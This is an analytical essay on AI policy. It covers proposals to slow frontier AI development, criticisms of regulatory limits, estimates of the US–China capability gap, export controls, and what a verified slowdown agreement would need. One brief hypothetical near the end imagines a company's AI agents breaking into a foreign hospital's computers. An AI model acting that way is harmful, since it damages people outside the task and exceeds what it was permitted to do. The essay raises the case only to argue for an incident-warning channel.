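*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a much longer delay. Under its plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have otherwise. The AI Futures Project does not predict that this will happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who used to work at OpenAI, explained the plan's principles in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Countries would slow AI research to an ordinary pace. Companies would publish their research, including how they train their models, and Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as exempting only the weights. The slower pace and the published research would let other companies and countries catch up. The deal would also be reversible. If it collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built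 under it so that nobody could race with the extra chips.

Under the plan, developers pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the best human experts, and stay paused until alignment is solved. Kokotajlo expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. If they had that decade and the help of a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers, he thinks they could plausibly solve it in a few years.

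A slower route to superintelligence would still change ordinary life extremely fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The plan mainly addresses loss of control and concentrated power, and it would do far less to slow economic disruption.

The authors put the chance of adopting the plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15% even if the plan goes ahead. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. Kokotajlo responded to a similar doubt by telling Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the compute stored up during the slowdown would make a breakdown more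 dangerous. Destroying that compute would address the problem, if governments were willing to do it.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, without waiting for a treaty, and then invite China to do the same. One early step would be a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development.

### "Too weak"

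Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes but doubts that it would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models, and he thinks a reluctant one could game its risk reports. An equally serious problem, if not a worse one, is that the proposal gives no numbers for its thresholds, which can't slow anyone until they are set. There may be little time to set them, since in September Amodei was worried about what AI agents could do within six to twelve months.

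Some critics also doubt that Anthropic wants strong limits. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, despite the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, adds that a draft Anthropic bill revealed in October would have overridden state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states go further. The bills a company supports are better evidence of what it wants than its essays, so it will be worth comparing the next bill Anthropic supports with the five principles.

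The best reply is that a weak limit can be strengthened later. Once an agency can enforce a 60-day wait, Congress can lengthen the wait without designing a new system. Larsen and Dean make the same argument for compute disclosures: if companies have already tested the process, a later law will be quicker to write and will work better. The argument depends on having time to tighten the limits, which the critics doubt.

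OpenAI argues that shared standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals. But if nobody can enforce the standards, a company can abandon them whenever that becomes profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes keep each other to a slower pace, as long as each quickly finds out when the other speeds up. A voluntary standard with good outside checks might therefore hold for a while. Amodei wants a law because a single company that ignored the standard could put everyone at risk.

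### "Too much power for officials"

Le Pogam, who objects to officials holding a kill switch over AI, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning those officials. He also expects the leading companies, with their large legal teams, to keep others out. Fist, Khan and colleagues share part of this worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They support preparing to pace AI but aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harms. They also want to avoid creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

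Defenders of limits answer that an unrestricted race concentrates power too. If one company automated its research and pulled far ahead, a few executives could control the most powerful AI in the world. Kokotajlo's plan would spread control more widely, because it has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Amodei would make officials follow a clear procedure before blocking a model, which would help but wouldn't restrain a government that ignores the courts.

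A limit on frontier AI would only partly protect the leading companies. It would slow them first and let those behind catch up. But it would protect them from a newcomer with a better method, which would hit the same limit before it could overtake them. Heavy legal costs would protect the leaders further.

How much power officials get depends on the type of limit. A fixed 90-day wait leaves them little to decide once it has started, and a court can easily check whether the time has passed. A cap on the share of compute used for capability research requires officials to judge what counts as capability research. A rule that safeguards must be "sufficient" gives officials the most discretion, because they could refuse almost any model and find a reason afterwards. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by fixing the length of the wait in law, making the agency publish its evidence for any extension,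 and letting companies appeal.

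## What happens if one country slows down

The most common objection to a federal speed limit is that it would bind American companies while Chinese companies carried on at full speed and took the lead. The most capable models would then come from developers that American regulators can't inspect, and an authoritarian government would have first use of them. On this view, the limit would make the world more dangerous even though it made American laboratories safer.

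Trump treats this as a reason not to slow down at all. In September he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Amodei accepts a milder version of the argument, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

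In Amodei's version, the United States has a lead of months that it can use to work on safety. Whether the objection succeeds then depends on how long that lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up.

### How large the lead is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. For that reason, a December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

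The gap is narrower than the difference in compute would suggest. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese developers rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates from past trends that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. It thinks China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

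A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 13/4 = 3¼ months. The 6.5 months from distillation equal two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes the estimate. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average.

The match is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and the Institute relied partly on experiments with one DeepSeek model, R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains rather more than 6.5 months in total, because a follower can also pick up research ideas and buy older training data at a fraction of the price.

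Chinese developers dispute some of this. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes its Kimi K3 model's improvement to a new architecture, not distillation. Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, but Anthropic is a competitor. The dispute matters for pacing because the more China learns from American models, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

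### Using less compute

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute or methods would cost a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. The Institute's figures allow a rough check. If American developers halved the compute they spend on capability research, they would lose one of their four doublings, or 3¼ months. The remaining gap depends on how much China would still gain from copying:

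| American compute for capability research | Advantage over China | Gap without copying | Gap if copying always closes half of it | Gap if copying is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Cut from 66% to 20% of all compute | 4.8-fold | 7.4 months | 3.7 months | 0.9 months |
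| Cut by three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The third row uses Larsen and Dean's example of moving compute from research to customers. Even with a cut that large, the United States stays ahead, though only barely in the last column.

The last column is probably too pessimistic for deep cuts. Copying helps a follower less as the gap closes, since nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly forbade his AI division to distill other companies' models partly for this reason. According to a Chinese report that AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites, he said that copying Claude could at best close the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

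On these figures, American developers could fall 6.5 to 13 months behind their former schedule before China caught up. That is enough time for a delay of several months, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, unless China slows down too, and it is far less than the many years Lifland wants. So ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could regulate without an agreement holds only for modest delays.

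It is uncertain how much time a compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which could make each doubling worth more than twice as many months. Halving the advantage would then remove more months from a larger lead, but it would still use up one doubling in four.

The table is also based on a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast in both countries. A freeze would reduce the American lead much more. If American compute stood still while China's grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's supply of AI chips has grown, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in about 28 months.

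### Holding finished models back

A delay before release affects the lead differently. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it at once. A Chinese developer would need 13 months to match it unaided. Copying the released model halves that time, so the developer catches up in mid-July.

Now suppose the company holds the model back until 1 July. The Chinese developer works for six months without it and has seven months of unaided work left. Copying the released model shortens that to three and a half, so it catches up in mid-October. The American lead in what each side has built grows from 6.5 months to 9.5, although the lead in what customers can buy shrinks to 3.5. The effect would be smaller if the Chinese developer could keep learning from older American models.

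ChinaTalk likewise expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. It also points out that they don't slow development, because capability grows as fast as before inside the company. Release delays therefore do less than other kinds of delay to prevent loss of control, although they give up the least lead.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards lasted, China would fall further behind, and the United States would have room for a deeper cut in compute. Delaying releases would then do less to hold China back, because China would already be learning less from them.

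Coding is the hardest skill to protect, because when a developer uses Claude to write software, the files it edits and the tests it runs are visible on the developer's machine even if Anthropic hides the model's reasoning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

### What would reverse the result

A rival that stole the leading country's model weights could close the gap very quickly. It would still need many chips to run the model at scale, and more to build a successor, but it might be able to use the stolen model for its own research immediately. A slowdown therefore protects the lead better if companies use the time to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

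A Chinese breakthrough in efficiency could also narrow the American lead. A method that made each chip four times as productive would gain Chinese developers 6.5 months if American companies couldn't copy it. They probably could, because most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that developers with little compute aren't especially likely to find such methods first, since those with more can run more experiments.

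New chips are the most predictable threat to the lead. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent. The US government returned the applications without acting on them. China's factories are much further from closing the gap. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese manufacturers struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

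The starting gap is also hard to measure, and a policy based on the latest release would change several times a year. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index when it was released in July. By mid-September it ranked ninth, as the Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could now widen to nine months.

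A country that is seven months behind may need more than seven months to catch up. If American companies are improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month gap now represents twice as much progress.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by smuggling chips and renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against large-scale renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

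ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. By the end of 2028, each tenth of the rented compute that the rule blocks would set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month.

Those months measure a lead in compute, however, and a one-month lead in compute produces less than a one-month lead in capability. If China lost all of the third of its compute that it rents, the American compute advantage would rise from 16-fold to 24-fold. By the Institute for Progress's conversion from compute to capability, that would add about two months to the gap without copying and one month to the gap with it. The rule would allow more room for delay, but far less than the six months in the headline.

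The rule could still hurt particular companies badly. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations told VOA that the gap could exceed a year without any overseas compute. Zhipu's next model, due in November, may slip into 2027. Much of the effect will depend on enforcement, because the rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, such as the next video in a feed, and officials will decide how broadly to read that exemption.

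Anthropic argues for tighter controls in its essay on AI leadership in 2028. The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

A wider lead helps safety only if the United States uses some of it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the real obstacle is anxiety about losing, which no benchmark will relieve. Trump's remarks support her view. He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", much more than Epoch's figure, but also that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

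Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A state that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has less reason to trust what the rival says about safety. Restrictions also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which would weaken American leverage later. A large lead can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might fear that its rival's AI will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and that this fear, even if mistaken, could make it quick to act in a crisis.

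The opposite argument is that China will accept limits only if it can't win the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this complicated talks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. The United States could then include access to chips in what it offers in return for inspections, but only if China still wants American chips by then.

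### What the governments have agreed

TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Beijing first responded to the American calls for pacing in September, dismissing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so China's hostility was unsurprising.

The Chinese government worries about AI. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that month about AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to the country's political security. Some of these fears, such as the fear that deepfakes will spread political rumours, have little to do with losing control of AI. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

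Two weeks after the American essay, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due in November.

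A warning channel could prevent a disaster if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for an attack. For the channel to work, Triolo told VOA, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff. California already requires incident reports, but they go to a state office.

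Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI.

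Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks countries to agree that:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
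- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. But leaders would not adopt the compact until their summit on 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The four guardrails, as announced, include no limit on the speed of AI development and no way for one country to check another.

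### What a verified agreement would need

If the United States wanted to slow down for longer than its lead allows, China would have to slow down too, and each side would want proof that the other was doing so. Under the Montreal Protocol, air samples could expose cheating, and countries that didn't join faced trade restrictions. An AI agreement would need something measurable, a way to inspect it, and a response to violations.

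Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Chips are the best candidate for counting, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them, housed in large buildings that use a lot of power. Epoch already tracks data centres from outside, including three sites near Johor in Malaysia that hold most of the overseas compute it links to Chinese tenants. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

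These counts have large gaps. Smugglers have put a false brand on Nvidia chips. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Nvidia can't track Huawei's chips, so if the November rule moves Chinese training from Malaysia to data centres in China with Huawei chips, it may make Chinese compute harder to count.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, so somebody would have to inspect the data centres or their records. Those records could be the compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI show that outsiders can work inside a laboratory. But the companies chose the organisations those evaluators come from, and inspectors from a rival state would be much harder to accept because each government would suspect them of spying. Trump has said he is "not looking to open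 it up" to China, and nothing the two countries have announced gives either one a right to inspect the other.

How reliable inspections need to be depends on how far ahead a country is. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and China secretly returns to full speed. China would gain half a month every month, so it would need a year to catch up. If inspectors caught it after three months, the United States would have lost only six weeks of its lead. The United States could therefore accept fairly slow inspections at first. China has no such lead, and would worry more about American cheating, which would put it further behind.

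Each side could already punish the other for breaking an agreement to slow down. The United States can tighten chip exports, China can cut off the minerals that chipmakers need, and both can go back to full speed. But they already use chips and minerals as leverage in their trade dispute. A penalty deters cheating only if the other side expects to escape it by complying, so an agreement would have to specify which restrictions would end if a country complies and which would return if it cheats.
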